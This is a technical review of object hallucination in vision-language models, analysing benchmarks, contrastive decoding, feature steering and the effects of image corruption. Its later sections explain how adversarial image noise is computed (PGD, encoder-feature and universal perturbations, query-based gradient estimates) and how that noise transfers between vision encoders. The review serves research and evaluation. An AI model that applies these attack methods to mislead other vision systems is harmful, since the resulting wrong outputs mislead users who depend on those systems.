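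Shen and colleagues also retrained models with extra weight on image-negative tokens. This lowered CHAIR_s in all five of their settings, for example from 54.2% to 51.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with captions of about the same length. Extra weight on image-positive tokens raised CHAIR_s in two settings and lowered it in three, so the paper's claim that such training increases hallucination is only partly true.

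### Black, masked and noise-mixed pictures

If the prior takes over as the image fades, models should drift towards the score they reach with no image. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, measured how far they drift. They blacked out part of each picture or mixed it with random noise, and tested seven open models, from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3-VL-32B. Besides POPE they used A-OKVQA, whose questions also need general knowledge, and MME, a broad set of yes-or-no questions. These averages are calculated from their results:

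| Accuracy in %, seven models | Clean | Half black | Three quarters black | Half noise | Three quarters noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 95.6 | 86.7 | 78.4 | 89.0 | 66.9 | 51.1 |
| A-OKVQA | 85.1 | 74.7 | 68.1 | 73.6 | 68.1 | 46.3 |
| MME | 84.6 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 52.9 |

Lan and colleagues see the losses as surprisingly small and argue that benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on the image. The losses look larger as a share of the visual gain. On POPE, blacking out three quarters of the picture removes 39% of that gain, and the heavier noise removes 64%. Models are clearly using what remains visible, and a quarter of a photograph is often enough to identify an object such as a couch.

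Their tests on single objects are more telling. They took POPE questions about objects that were present and blacked out each object, either along its outline or with a box. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" for 99% of the original pictures, 94% with the outline filled in and 84% with the box. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 93%, 75% and 44%. A black silhouette still shows an object's shape, and a model could still make a reasonable guess about what a box hides. The fairest version used an image generator to replace the object with an unrelated one, which made "no" the right answer. LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 63% of the time, Gemma 3 50% and Qwen3-VL-4B 27%. The surrounding scene was apparently enough for these models to confirm an object that was no longer there.

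A model's preference for an answer can also weaken without changing the answer. Lan and colleagues computed the margin $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$ for each question. Masking the object lowered this margin but usually left it above zero, so the model still answered "yes". Accuracy doesn't change until the margin crosses zero.

How much accuracy a model keeps without visual evidence depends on the type of question. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B after replacing pictures with plain grey or pure noise. The model kept 66% of its accuracy on "filter" questions, such as whether the glass bottle is open or closed, but only 32% on questions about relations between objects. Gupta and colleagues attribute the good results on "filter" and "choose" questions to language priors. The evidence is weak for "choose" questions, such as whether a chain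 is black or yellow, because the model kept only 51% of its original 89% accuracy. That is about 46%, and guessing between two options would give 50%.

### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues also used noise to build a remedy, visual contrastive decoding (VCD). Like SAVER, it changes the scores for the next word without retraining the model. The model processes both the clean and the noised image, and VCD subtracts part of the second set of logits from the first:

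$$p_{\text{vcd}}(y) = \text{softmax}\big[(1 + \alpha)\, z(y \mid v) - \alpha\, z(y \mid v')\big]$$

Words that the noised image favours lose ground. In the simplified sum from the start of this section, the result works out as

$$z_{\text{vcd}}(y) = \text{prior}(y) + \big[1 + \alpha(1 - \lambda)\big] \cdot \text{evidence}(y)$$

so the prior stays as it was and the evidence counts for more. With $\alpha = 1$ and a noised image at $\lambda = 0.25$, the bear's logit rises from 5 to 8 and the cat's stays at 3. This works only if noise weakens the evidence and does nothing else.

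Subtraction can also promote absurd words that scored very low on the noised image. VCD therefore discards every word whose probability on the clean image is less than $\beta$ times the top word's, where $\beta$ is usually 0.1. Leng and colleagues call this the adaptive plausibility constraint.

On POPE's random split, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7%, and it improved all three tested models on every split. The baseline was direct sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word, would have been a stronger baseline.

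### The dispute over the gains on POPE

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that these gains have nothing to do with hallucination. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding and recorded both accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. Half of POPE's questions concern present objects, so those two figures determine the two kinds of error:

| Error rate in % | MSCOCO random: present objects missed | MSCOCO random: absent objects confirmed | GQA adversarial: present objects missed | GQA adversarial: absent objects confirmed |
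|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 23.7 | 2.1 | 15.1 | 23.1 |
| Noised image only | 45.1 | 1.5 | 37.2 | 19.8 |
| VCD | 15.0 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 35.3 |

With the noised image, the model mostly said "no", missing far more objects and inventing slightly fewer. Subtracting the logits from the noised image pushes the answer towards "yes", whatever the picture shows. On the MSCOCO questions, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, this raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%, even though the share of absent objects it confirmed nearly quadrupled. On the questions about GQA, another collection of photographs, the model already said "yes" too often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

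Yin and colleagues matched VCD without a second image. Whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close, they forced a "yes", and accuracy on the MSCOCO random split rose to 89.6%.

The plausibility constraint explains much of the rest of VCD's improvement. In one example, the model assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes". Direct sampling would answer "yes" about one time in eleven, but the constraint removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no". For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the constraint alone gave nearly all of VCD's improvement over sampling on GQA's popular and adversarial splits, and 1.6 of the 2.8 points on the random split.

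Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked inside LLaVA-1.5 and extended the criticism to captions. VCD moved 96.5% of the model's false "yes" answers further towards "yes". The size of the push separated false from correct "yes" answers with an AUC of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. In captions, greedy decoding without any contrast did best on all three models:

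| CHAIR_s in % | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

In Leng and colleagues' results, InstructBLIP's gain from VCD on the MSCOCO random split came from precision, which rose from 81.7% to 88.6% while recall stayed at 79%. The share of absent objects it confirmed therefore fell from about 18% to 10%, which a push towards "yes" cannot explain. But the baseline was again direct sampling. When Ma and colleagues compared VCD with greedy decoding on the same photographs, InstructBLIP lost about half a point on two splits and gained 0.1 on the third. LLaVA-1.5 gained 4.6 points on the popular split in Ma and colleagues' test but 0.4 in Yin and colleagues' test, so the size of the effect varies widely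 between implementations.

Zhao and colleagues offer some support for the idea behind VCD. In captions, the difference between runs with and without visual features predicted hallucinated tokens with an AUC of 0.588, which is better than chance but of little practical use. The model's uncertainty (entropy) was a better predictor. Zhao and colleagues report that it did worse, with an AUC of 0.380, but reversing the ranking gives 0.620.

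Later papers have partly adjusted to these objections. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its tests with greedy decoding and reports that its method still lowers hallucination. This answers the objection about sampling for that method but not for VCD. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports both accuracy and the imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers. However, the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still lists contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination.

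On balance, the critics are right about VCD, at least for the models they tested. The language-prior hypothesis still holds in a narrower form, in which noise makes a model invent more when it has to name something, as in a caption or a question about a banana's colour. When the model can answer "no", noise mostly makes it miss things that are there. This may be one reason why altered images did more harm in SHALE's generative test than in its discriminative one.

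### Unstable features

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, attribute hallucination to an earlier stage, the vision encoder. They made 50 slightly noised copies of each picture and measured how much each of the encoder's features varied. Most barely changed, but about 15% varied a lot even though the picture's content stayed the same. The encoder and the language model are mostly trained separately, so the language model may mistake these fluctuations for evidence of an object.

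In the bear example, the evidence changes rather than fades. Suppose a disturbed feature adds 6 to the logit of "kettle", whose prior is −1. "Kettle" then scores 5, the same as the bear on the clean image, so any weakening of the bear's evidence puts "kettle" ahead. The prior didn't contribute to this mistake, since a kettle is unlikely to be on a couch.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues averaged the features of $m$ noised copies:

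$$\bar f = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(v + \epsilon_i)$$

If the fluctuations are independent, averaging over $m$ copies divides their variance by $m$ and leaves the stable part unchanged. A single noised copy increased hallucination, but averaging many copies reduced it, and adding more copies reduced it further. The language prior alone can't easily explain this, because the noised copies contain no information that the clean picture lacks.

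Averaging requires running the encoder many times, so Liu and colleagues developed a shortcut called VTI. It uses 50 examples to find the direction in which averaging shifts the features, then shifts every new picture's features in that direction. It also applies a second shift to the language model. With both shifts, LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy rose from 79.8% to 86.5%.

That comparison has the same weakness as VCD's. The paper gives beam search, a relative of greedy decoding, as its default, but its baselines of 79.8% for LLaVA-1.5 and 76.3% for InstructBLIP equal the averages of Leng and colleagues' results for direct sampling, so some of the gain may come from the change of decoding method. According to *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026), VTI also changes when a model stops writing, and shorter captions lower CHAIR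 on their own. In *Revis* (2026), VTI lowered CHAIR_s from 14% to 9%, but it also lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, from 70.2 to 56.4. The averaging experiment is better evidence for unstable features than VTI's results.

The two accounts predict different mistakes. If the prior causes hallucinations, models should invent likely objects, do worse as the picture loses information, and make different mistakes when they share an encoder but have different language models. If unstable features cause them, the invented objects can be unlikely and can appear even when the picture looks clear, and models with the same encoder should tend to fail on the same pictures.

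The common and co-occurring objects that Leng and colleagues reported are consistent with hallucinations coming from the prior. SHALE's results fit unstable features better, since barely visible adversarial noise did far more harm than visible corruption. Bendre and colleagues' results also count against the prior. They compared the logit of each object in the captions on the clean and noised images. If hallucinated objects came from the prior, the clean image should raise their logits less than those of real objects. It raised them more in all three models, by an average of 0.45 in LLaVA-1.5, against 0.21 for real objects. Both mechanisms probably operate, and a damaged image can trigger either.

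### Whether models admit that they can't see

A model that recognised an unreadable image could avoid both kinds of error by saying so. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a third option to the yes-or-no questions and counted how often models chose it:

| "Unknown" chosen, in % | Clean | Three quarters black | Three quarters noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
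| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 5 | 81 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 9 | 78 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Molmo-7B | 1 | 2 | 16 | 0 |

Only Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 chose "unknown" often, and only for heavy noise. Abstaining made sense there, because without that option their POPE accuracy on those pictures was 60% and 54%, the lowest of the seven models. Size may help, since these two models were the largest, but seven models are too few to tell. With no image at all (last column), six of the seven models never chose "unknown", including the two that had chosen it for most of the noisy pictures.

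## How adversarial noise is made and what it does to hallucination scores

People can barely see adversarial noise, but it did far more harm than visible corruption in SHALE because a program calculates how to change each pixel to mislead the model.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of these programs are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first chooses a loss $L$, a number that grows as the reply gets worse. For the question "Is there a teddy bear?", the loss could be $-\log p(\text{yes})$, which rises as the model becomes less likely to give the correct answer. The aim is to find the noise that raises the loss most without exceeding the budget:

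$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta) \quad \text{with } |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased. Training a network uses gradients too, but it changes the weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and changes the picture:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big[\,x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\,\big]$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has left its allowed range to the nearest permitted one. Here is the third step for three made-up pixel values, with ε = 8 and $\alpha$ = 3 on the scale from 0 to 255:

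| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 120 | 64 | 247 |
| Allowed range | 112 to 128 | 56 to 72 | 239 to 255 |
| After two steps | 126 | 64 | 253 |
| Gradient | +0.03 | −0.90 | +0.001 |
| After moving by 3 | 129 | 61 | 256 |
| After projection | 128 | 61 | 255 |

The first value exceeded its budget and the third exceeded the brightest possible value, so the projection moved both back to their limits. The second had by far the largest gradient but moved no further than the others. PGD then recalculates the gradient for the new picture and repeats the step.

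Such small changes work because their effects on the loss add up across pixel values. For small noise, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_k g_k \delta_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient for pixel value $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the change to that value. A 336×336 RGB image has 338,688 values. If all the gradient entries had the same size $g$, changing each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign would raise the loss by $338{,}688 \, g \varepsilon$. With random signs, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is only $\sqrt{338{,}688} \, g \varepsilon$, or about $582 \, g \varepsilon$. Real gradients are uneven, so the advantage is smaller but still large. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded more than 79% of the time, even when the noise could contain only coarse patterns or only fine ones.

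### Targets and access

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong reply, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as a description of a giraffe.

Many attacks ignore the reply and work on the encoder's features $e(x)$. The untargeted version pushes them as far as possible from the features of the clean image:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \lVert e(x + \delta) - e(x) \rVert^2$$

The targeted version pulls the image's features towards those of a giraffe photograph instead. Other attacks calculate the loss from the words of the reply. This gives the attacker more control over what the model writes, but the gradient then has to pass through the language model as well. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that computing one noise pattern for LLaVA-1.5 this way took 20.4 hours,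 compared with between 3.2 and 3.7 hours for attacks on the encoder alone.

PGD needs a model's weights to calculate a gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the tested model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the noise on a surrogate encoder, and success depends on how similarly the tested model reacts to it. An attacker who can only send images and read replies can still estimate a gradient by making small random changes to an image and recording which ones raise the loss.

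An attack on the encoder's features can succeed without causing hallucination. In a photo of a bear, for example, the attack disrupts the features that represent the bear, but the loss doesn't determine whether the model then describes a cat that isn't there, omits the bear or writes nonsense.

### POPE scores under attack

In *ORCA*, Yu, Jalaian and Bastian (2025) tested three models on 300 questions from each of POPE's three splits, using clean pictures and pictures altered by two attacks. Adversarial Illusions computes noise on the model ImageBind to make the picture's features resemble those of something it doesn't show. AttackVLM combines a surrogate model, UniDiffuser, with queries. The paper calls Adversarial Illusions a white-box attack because it uses ImageBind's weights, but for the three tested models it is a transfer attack. The noise limits are printed as 16/225 and 8/225, presumably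 meaning 16/255 and 8/255.

Under both attacks, mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 50.00% and an F1 of 66.67% on two of the splits, the same F1 that MultiModal-GPT got by answering "yes" to every question. With 150 present and 150 absent objects, constant "yes" answers have a precision of 150/300 and a recall of 150/150, which gives

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.6667$$

The attack did little to cause this. On the clean pictures of the hardest split, mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 51.00% and an F1 of 67.11%, which means it already said that 147 of the 150 absent objects were present. Its accuracy was so close to 50% that it had little room to fall.

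The same arithmetic recovers both kinds of error for the other models. If $E$ is the number of wrong answers, the number of correctly confirmed objects is $F1 \cdot E / (2 - 2 \cdot F1)$, and the rest follows. These are the totals over the three splits, with 450 present and 450 absent objects:

| | Clean | Adversarial Illusions | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl, present objects missed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
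| mPLUG-Owl, absent objects confirmed | 431 | 446 | 447 |
| MiniGPT-4, present objects missed | 73 | 27 | 11 |
| MiniGPT-4, absent objects confirmed | 176 | 312 | 293 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, present objects missed | 63 | 154 | 147 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, absent objects confirmed | 51 | 31 | 6 |

All three models lost accuracy, but the attacks made MiniGPT-4 invent far more objects and Qwen-VL-Chat invent fewer. Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy fell because it overlooked more than twice as many objects as before. Random noise had a similar effect on LLaVA-1.5, and "Same Answer, Different Representations" also found that altering pictures turned false "yes" answers into "no" but lowered recall.

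Much of this effect does not show up in the F1 score. On the random split, Adversarial Illusions raised MiniGPT-4's false "yes" answers from 45 to 93, but F1 fell only from 76.2% to 74.1% because the model also missed fewer objects. A model that ignores the image and answers "yes" to a share $r$ of the questions has an expected F1 of about $r/(r + 0.5)$. Coin flips therefore score about 50% and a constant "yes" about 67%, so an F1 in the sixties can come from a model that has stopped using the image.

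In *Cure or Poison?* (2025), LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE fell from 84% to 55% when the question appeared as text inside the picture, and the model answered "yes" 99% of the time.

POPE can also miss the hallucination that an attacker intended. If noise makes the model mistake a couch for a giraffe, the test will detect it only if one of the six questions happens to be about giraffes. Scoring captions avoids this limitation, but Yu and colleagues found little change in them. On 50 pictures from AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose in five of the six combinations of model and attack, by at most 2.9 points. The share of captions with any hallucination fell in five of the six. Neither result is strong evidence, because with 50 pictures a single caption moves the second share by two points.

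### Recovery by cross-checking

ORCA is a method for correcting such errors. A language model without access to the image generates questions for the tested model and three smaller vision models, including an object detector. If their answers disagree, it generates questions about details. For example, if the tested model's answer includes a person in a brown shirt, ORCA prompts the others to identify what is wearing a brown shirt. It repeats this up to three times before deciding.

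| Average POPE accuracy in % | Clean | Adversarial Illusions | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl alone → with ORCA | 52.1 → 92.3 | 50.4 → 85.0 | 50.3 → 87.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 alone → with ORCA | 72.3 → 93.0 | 62.3 → 84.6 | 66.2 → 86.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat alone → with ORCA | 87.3 → 93.0 | 79.4 → 79.8 | 83.0 → 83.7 |

The paper reports an average gain of 20.11 points under attack, although its tables yield 19.1. Nearly all of the gain comes from the two weaker models. mPLUG-Owl adds almost no information when it answers "yes" to everything, so the 85% must come mainly from the other vision models. Yu and colleagues don't report how those models score without mPLUG-Owl. Qwen-VL-Chat, the only one of the three that was already fairly accurate, gained less than a point, and on the hardest split ORCA lowered its accuracy under Adversarial Illusions from 79.7% to 77.0%.

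With ORCA, models invent fewer objects. On the random split under the Adversarial Illusions attack, mPLUG-Owl's false "yes" answers fell from 146 to 6, though its missed objects rose from 0 to 36. The share of captions with a hallucination fell in every comparison, including from 74% to 38% for MiniGPT-4 under the same attack. But Yu and colleagues left out AMBER's measure of how many real objects a caption covers, so shorter captions may explain part of the improvement. ORCA also takes about 33 times as long as the model alone.

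### One noise pattern for every picture

PGD normally computes new noise for each picture, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many pictures. Kim and colleagues computed one from 200,000 photographs, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and without using any text.

Kim and colleagues first looked for the part of the image encoder most vulnerable to noise. In each layer, attention determines which patches of the image each patch draws information from, and "value" vectors carry that information. When LLaVA-1.5 had to name the main object in a picture, noise aimed at the value vectors of all layers changed 21.8% of its answers, while noise aimed only at those in the middle layers changed 93.6%. The researchers suggest that the middle layers combine information from across the picture, so damage there spreads furthest.

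| Score, clean → universal noise | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random split | 88.1 → 51.6 | 88.1 → 69.5 | 84.4 → 55.6 |
| VQAv2, general questions | 80.0 → 0.3 | 75.6 → 46.8 | 78.8 → 42.8 |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 73.4 → 0.7 | 54.3 → 44.6 | 76.0 → 66.3 |

LLaVA-1.5 had mostly stopped giving usable answers, and Kim and colleagues describe its replies as often repetitive or meaningless. Guessing could explain its POPE score but not the other two, because a model that guessed would get far more than 0.7% right on ScienceQA and would also get many of VQAv2's yes-or-no questions right. A scoring program that counts every reply without a "no" as a "yes" would give LLaVA-1.5's unusable replies 50% on POPE.

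To judge hallucination in captions, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the replies to the clean and the noised picture and asked for a score from 1 (no hallucination) to 10. LLaVA-1.5's average rose from 2.25 to 9.30 and Qwen2.5-VL's from 2.59 to 8.60. They told GPT-4o to treat refusals and irrelevant text as severe factual deviation, so a reply that repeats one word can score as badly as a fluent description of an invented scene. GPT-4o also compared the two replies with each other instead of with the picture, so if only the clean reply contained a hallucination, the correction would count against the model. The scores show that the noise changed the replies drastically, but they don't measure how much the models invented.

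In *Mirage in the Eyes*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed noise to cause hallucinations in otherwise fluent captions. They noticed that detailed captions tend to describe what is visible first and then add loosely related remarks, as do the GPT-written examples used to train many models. The shift often occurs at an "attention sink", a token such as a full stop that receives a very large share of the attention from later words. The attack creates more of these sinks. With GPT-4 as the judge, hallucinated sentences increased by up to 10.9% and hallucinated words by up to 12.7% across six models. The attack also transferred to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. These increases look modest beside Kim and colleagues' scores, but they are better evidence of hallucination because the replies remained coherent.

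### Noise that reduces hallucination

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison as Cure*, used the same kind of optimisation to make answers more accurate. Their method, VAP, works without the correct answer. Instead, it searches for noise that makes the model's answer agree with the model's own free description of the picture and disagree with its description of a heavily noised copy. The disagreement is meant to weaken the language prior, as in visual contrastive decoding.

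VAP estimates the gradient from replies alone:

$$\nabla_x L \approx \frac{1}{N\beta} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[L(x + \beta\gamma_n) - L(x)\big]\,\gamma_n$$

Each $\gamma_n$ is a random pattern, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $N$ is 10. The sum adds patterns that raise the score $L$ and subtracts those that lower it, so it points roughly in the direction that increases $L$.

Adversarial noise limited to 2 steps per pixel value raised accuracy for all eight tested models on all three POPE splits, mostly by about one point. On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5 improved from 79.8% to 81.0%. Its precision and recall imply that the share of present objects it missed fell from 9.3% to 8.0%, and the share of absent objects it confirmed fell from 31.1% to 30.2%. Because both error rates fell, the noise didn't simply push the model towards "yes" or "no". The largest published gain, 2.8 points for InternVL2,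 looks too high, since that model's precision and recall imply a gain of about 1.8 points.

The effect on captions was smaller still. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s for short captions fell from 6.6% to 6.5% on 1,000 pictures, a difference of one caption. Zhang and colleagues also chose separate settings for each model, which may account for some of the improvement. The consistency of the improvement across models is more convincing than any single gain.

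Random noise of the same strength did worse than VAP on all eight models, so the direction of the noise matters as well as its size, as the sum $\sum_k g_k \delta_k$ predicts. Reversing the sign of every $\delta_k$ reverses the change in loss, so for any small noise that raises the loss there is an equally small one that lowers it. But when Zhang and colleagues increased the noise budget for InternVL2 to 16 or more, accuracy fell below its level on clean pictures, even though the noise was still optimized to help.

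### Whether an adversarial error is a hallucination

If noise makes a model report a cat that isn't there, that is still a hallucination. It is less clear whether the same thing goes wrong inside the model as in an ordinary hallucination.

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Uncertainty Principle* that vulnerability to adversarial noise and hallucination are opposite failures. They measure how closely an input aligns with the gradient of its loss. In image classifiers, the images with strong alignment are the easiest to misclassify after adding a little noise. In text-only language models, prompts with unusually weak alignment leave many continuations open and lead to more hallucination. However, they compare two different kinds of model, and a vision-language model could fail in both ways at once.

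Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for differences within vision-language models. The last layer of such a model combines many internal features into a score for each possible output. Huang and colleagues treat every feature as evidence for or against an output $j$ and add up the two sides separately. They then calculate

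$$\text{conflict} = \sum_j \eta_j^+ \, \eta_j^-, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \sum_j \exp(-e_j^-)$$

Here $\eta_j^+$ and $\eta_j^-$ are the normalised support for and opposition to output $j$, and $e_j^-$ is the total evidence against it. Conflict is high when an output has both strong support and strong opposition, and ignorance is high when the model has little evidence against any output.

They tested how well each signal separates wrong answers from right ones, using the AUC. The corrupted and restyled pictures included blur, noise, pixelation and three painting styles:

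| AUC | Conflict, four smaller models | Ignorance, four smaller models | Conflict, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Ignorance, Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination questions, unaltered pictures | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.759 | 0.665 |
| Corruption and style | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.714 |

In the smaller models, conflict was the better signal for ordinary hallucinations, while ignorance worked better for corrupted or restyled pictures. Both worked about equally well for adversarial noise. Huang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come from contradictory evidence and that errors on altered pictures come from missing evidence. They also found that adversarial pictures gave the most distinct signals of any group, but only in some layers.

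The pattern has exceptions. For hallucinations in InternVL2.5, ignorance was a better signal than conflict (0.768 against 0.611). In the 72-billion-parameter model, conflict was the better signal for all three groups, so the contrast between them largely disappeared. *HalluPrism* (2026) interprets such signals more cautiously. It records how a model's confidence changes when the image is disturbed or missing and when the checks are rephrased. It treats the result as a profile of behaviour that can guide corrections, not as a separation of hidden causes.

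Huang and colleagues' comparison also does not separate the cause of an error from its type. Every question about an adversarial picture asked whether the image showed its true label, so the right answer was always "yes" and every error was a false "no". DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny answered only 20.8% of these questions correctly. The hallucination questions included many about absent objects, for which the error is a false "yes". The different signals may therefore reflect the difference between overlooking things and inventing them.

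There is some evidence that false answers about attacked and clean pictures share a common weakness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), training a model on adversarial images further improved its POPE results, even though its encoder was already robust. A more direct test would compare a model's internal signals when it gives a false "yes" only after an attack with its signals when it gives a false "yes" to the same questions about clean pictures. MiniGPT-4 would suit this test because it gave 136 more false "yes" answers under Adversarial Illusions than on clean pictures.

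## Why the same adversarial noise harms some architectures more than others

On *Dysca*'s adversarial images, InternLM-XComposer fell from 71.40 points to 30.28, while its successor, InternLM-XComposer2, fell only from 79.13 to 76.60. The noise was designed to mislead EVA-CLIP ViT-G, the vision encoder used by the first model but not the second. Using the targeted encoder explains most of the large losses in *Dysca* and *SHALE*, but some models don't fit the pattern. A model that resists noise made for a different encoder may still be easy to attack through its own.

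### Dysca's scores by vision encoder

*Dysca*'s noise comes from a PGD attack on the encoder of InstructBLIP, in the version that uses the language model Flan-T5-XL. This version and 25 other models then answered questions about the resulting pictures. Twelve of the 26 models use EVA-CLIP ViT-G. These are some of the results:

| Model | Vision encoder | No image | Clean | Adversarial | Visual gain lost |
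|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, Flan-T5-XL (attacked) | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 34.5 | 66.5 | 33.0 | 105% |
| BLIP-2, Flan-T5-XL | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 35.4 | 65.3 | 32.6 | 109% |
| MiniGPT-4, LLaMA2-7B | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 34.8 | 56.6 | 33.6 | 106% |
| InternLM-XComposer | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 32.3 | 71.4 | 30.3 | 105% |
| MiniGPT-v2, LLaMA2-7B | EVA-CLIP ViT-G | 35.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | CLIP ViT-L | 35.2 | 59.2 | 56.9 | 10% |
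| InternLM-XComposer2 | CLIP ViT-L | 32.8 | 79.1 | 76.6 | 5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | CLIP ViT-L | 35.0 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 11% |
| MiniCPM-V2.5 | SigLIP | 35.0 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 8% |
| GLM-4V | EVA2-CLIP-E | 35.1 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 3% |

The last column gives the loss as a share of the visual gain, calculated from the published scores. This assumes that the no-image score averages the same question types as the other scores.

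Of the twelve models with EVA-CLIP ViT-G, all except MiniGPT-v2 did worse on the adversarial pictures than with no picture. Those eleven lost 25.0 points on average. The other 14 models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, lost 1.4 to 4.3 points, with an average of 2.7. These losses were 3% to 18% of their visual gain.

BLIP-2 with the language model OPT-7B lost only 7.8 points, but its visual gain was just 4.3 points. InternLM-XComposer lost more points than the attacked model, mainly because it started higher. Both ended near their no-image scores.

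*Dysca* treats every model except the attacked one as a black box. The other three InstructBLIP versions aren't really black boxes, because they contain the same frozen encoder as the attacked model. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether noise transfers between encoders, but they do show that changing the language model doesn't protect against the noise.

The noise can transfer poorly even between related encoders. GLM-4V and Emu2-Chat both use EVA2-CLIP-E, which is from the same family as EVA-CLIP ViT-G, but they lost only 1.4 and 1.7 points.

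Some of the adversarial scores look like copying errors. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both score 34.42 with Vicuna-7B and 31.77 with Vicuna-13B, and two InstructBLIP versions with different language models both score 32.95. Three exact matches across some 156,000 questions are unlikely, even though models that can't use the picture might end up with similar scores. The pattern doesn't depend on these rows, because InternLM-XComposer, the three BLIP-2 versions and MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA2-7B all collapsed too, with different scores.

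### The same comparison on SHALE

Yan and colleagues don't list the models' encoders or compare models by encoder. The grouping below is therefore not theirs. It combines their generative scores with the encoders listed in Dysca. Five of their models use EVA-CLIP ViT-G, which was also the surrogate encoder for SHALE's noise:

| Group | Drop in the non-hallucination rate, in points | Average |
|---|---|---|
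| Surrogate's encoder | InternLM-XComposer 21.4; InstructBLIP with Vicuna-13B 22.5, Flan-T5-XL 26.4, Vicuna-7B 26.7, Flan-T5-XXL 26.9 | 123.9 / 5 = 24.8 |
| Other encoders | InternVL3-8B 1.2, LLaVA-1.5-7B 2.5, InternLM-XComposer2 3.0, Otter 4.1, LLaVA-1.5-13B 4.3, DeepSeek-VL2 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.7, MiniCPM-V2.5 5.0, Qwen-VL-7B 7.1, mPLUG-Owl2 7.9, GLM-4V 8.8, InternVL2-8B 10.3, InternVL3-14B 10.5, Qwen-VL-Max 11.1, Shikra 14.5, Phi-3-Vision 24.2 | 123.7 / 16 = 7.7 |

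The three InternVL models, DeepSeek-VL2, Qwen-VL-Max and Gemini 2.0 Flash don't appear in Dysca, so placing them in the second group assumes that none of them uses EVA-CLIP ViT-G. Without them, the group's average is 8.1 points, so the assumption hardly matters.

The discriminative test separates the groups more cleanly, although the losses are smaller. The five models with the surrogate's encoder lost between 5.7 and 7.9 points, averaging 6.7, while the other sixteen lost between 0.7 and 3.8, averaging 2.2.

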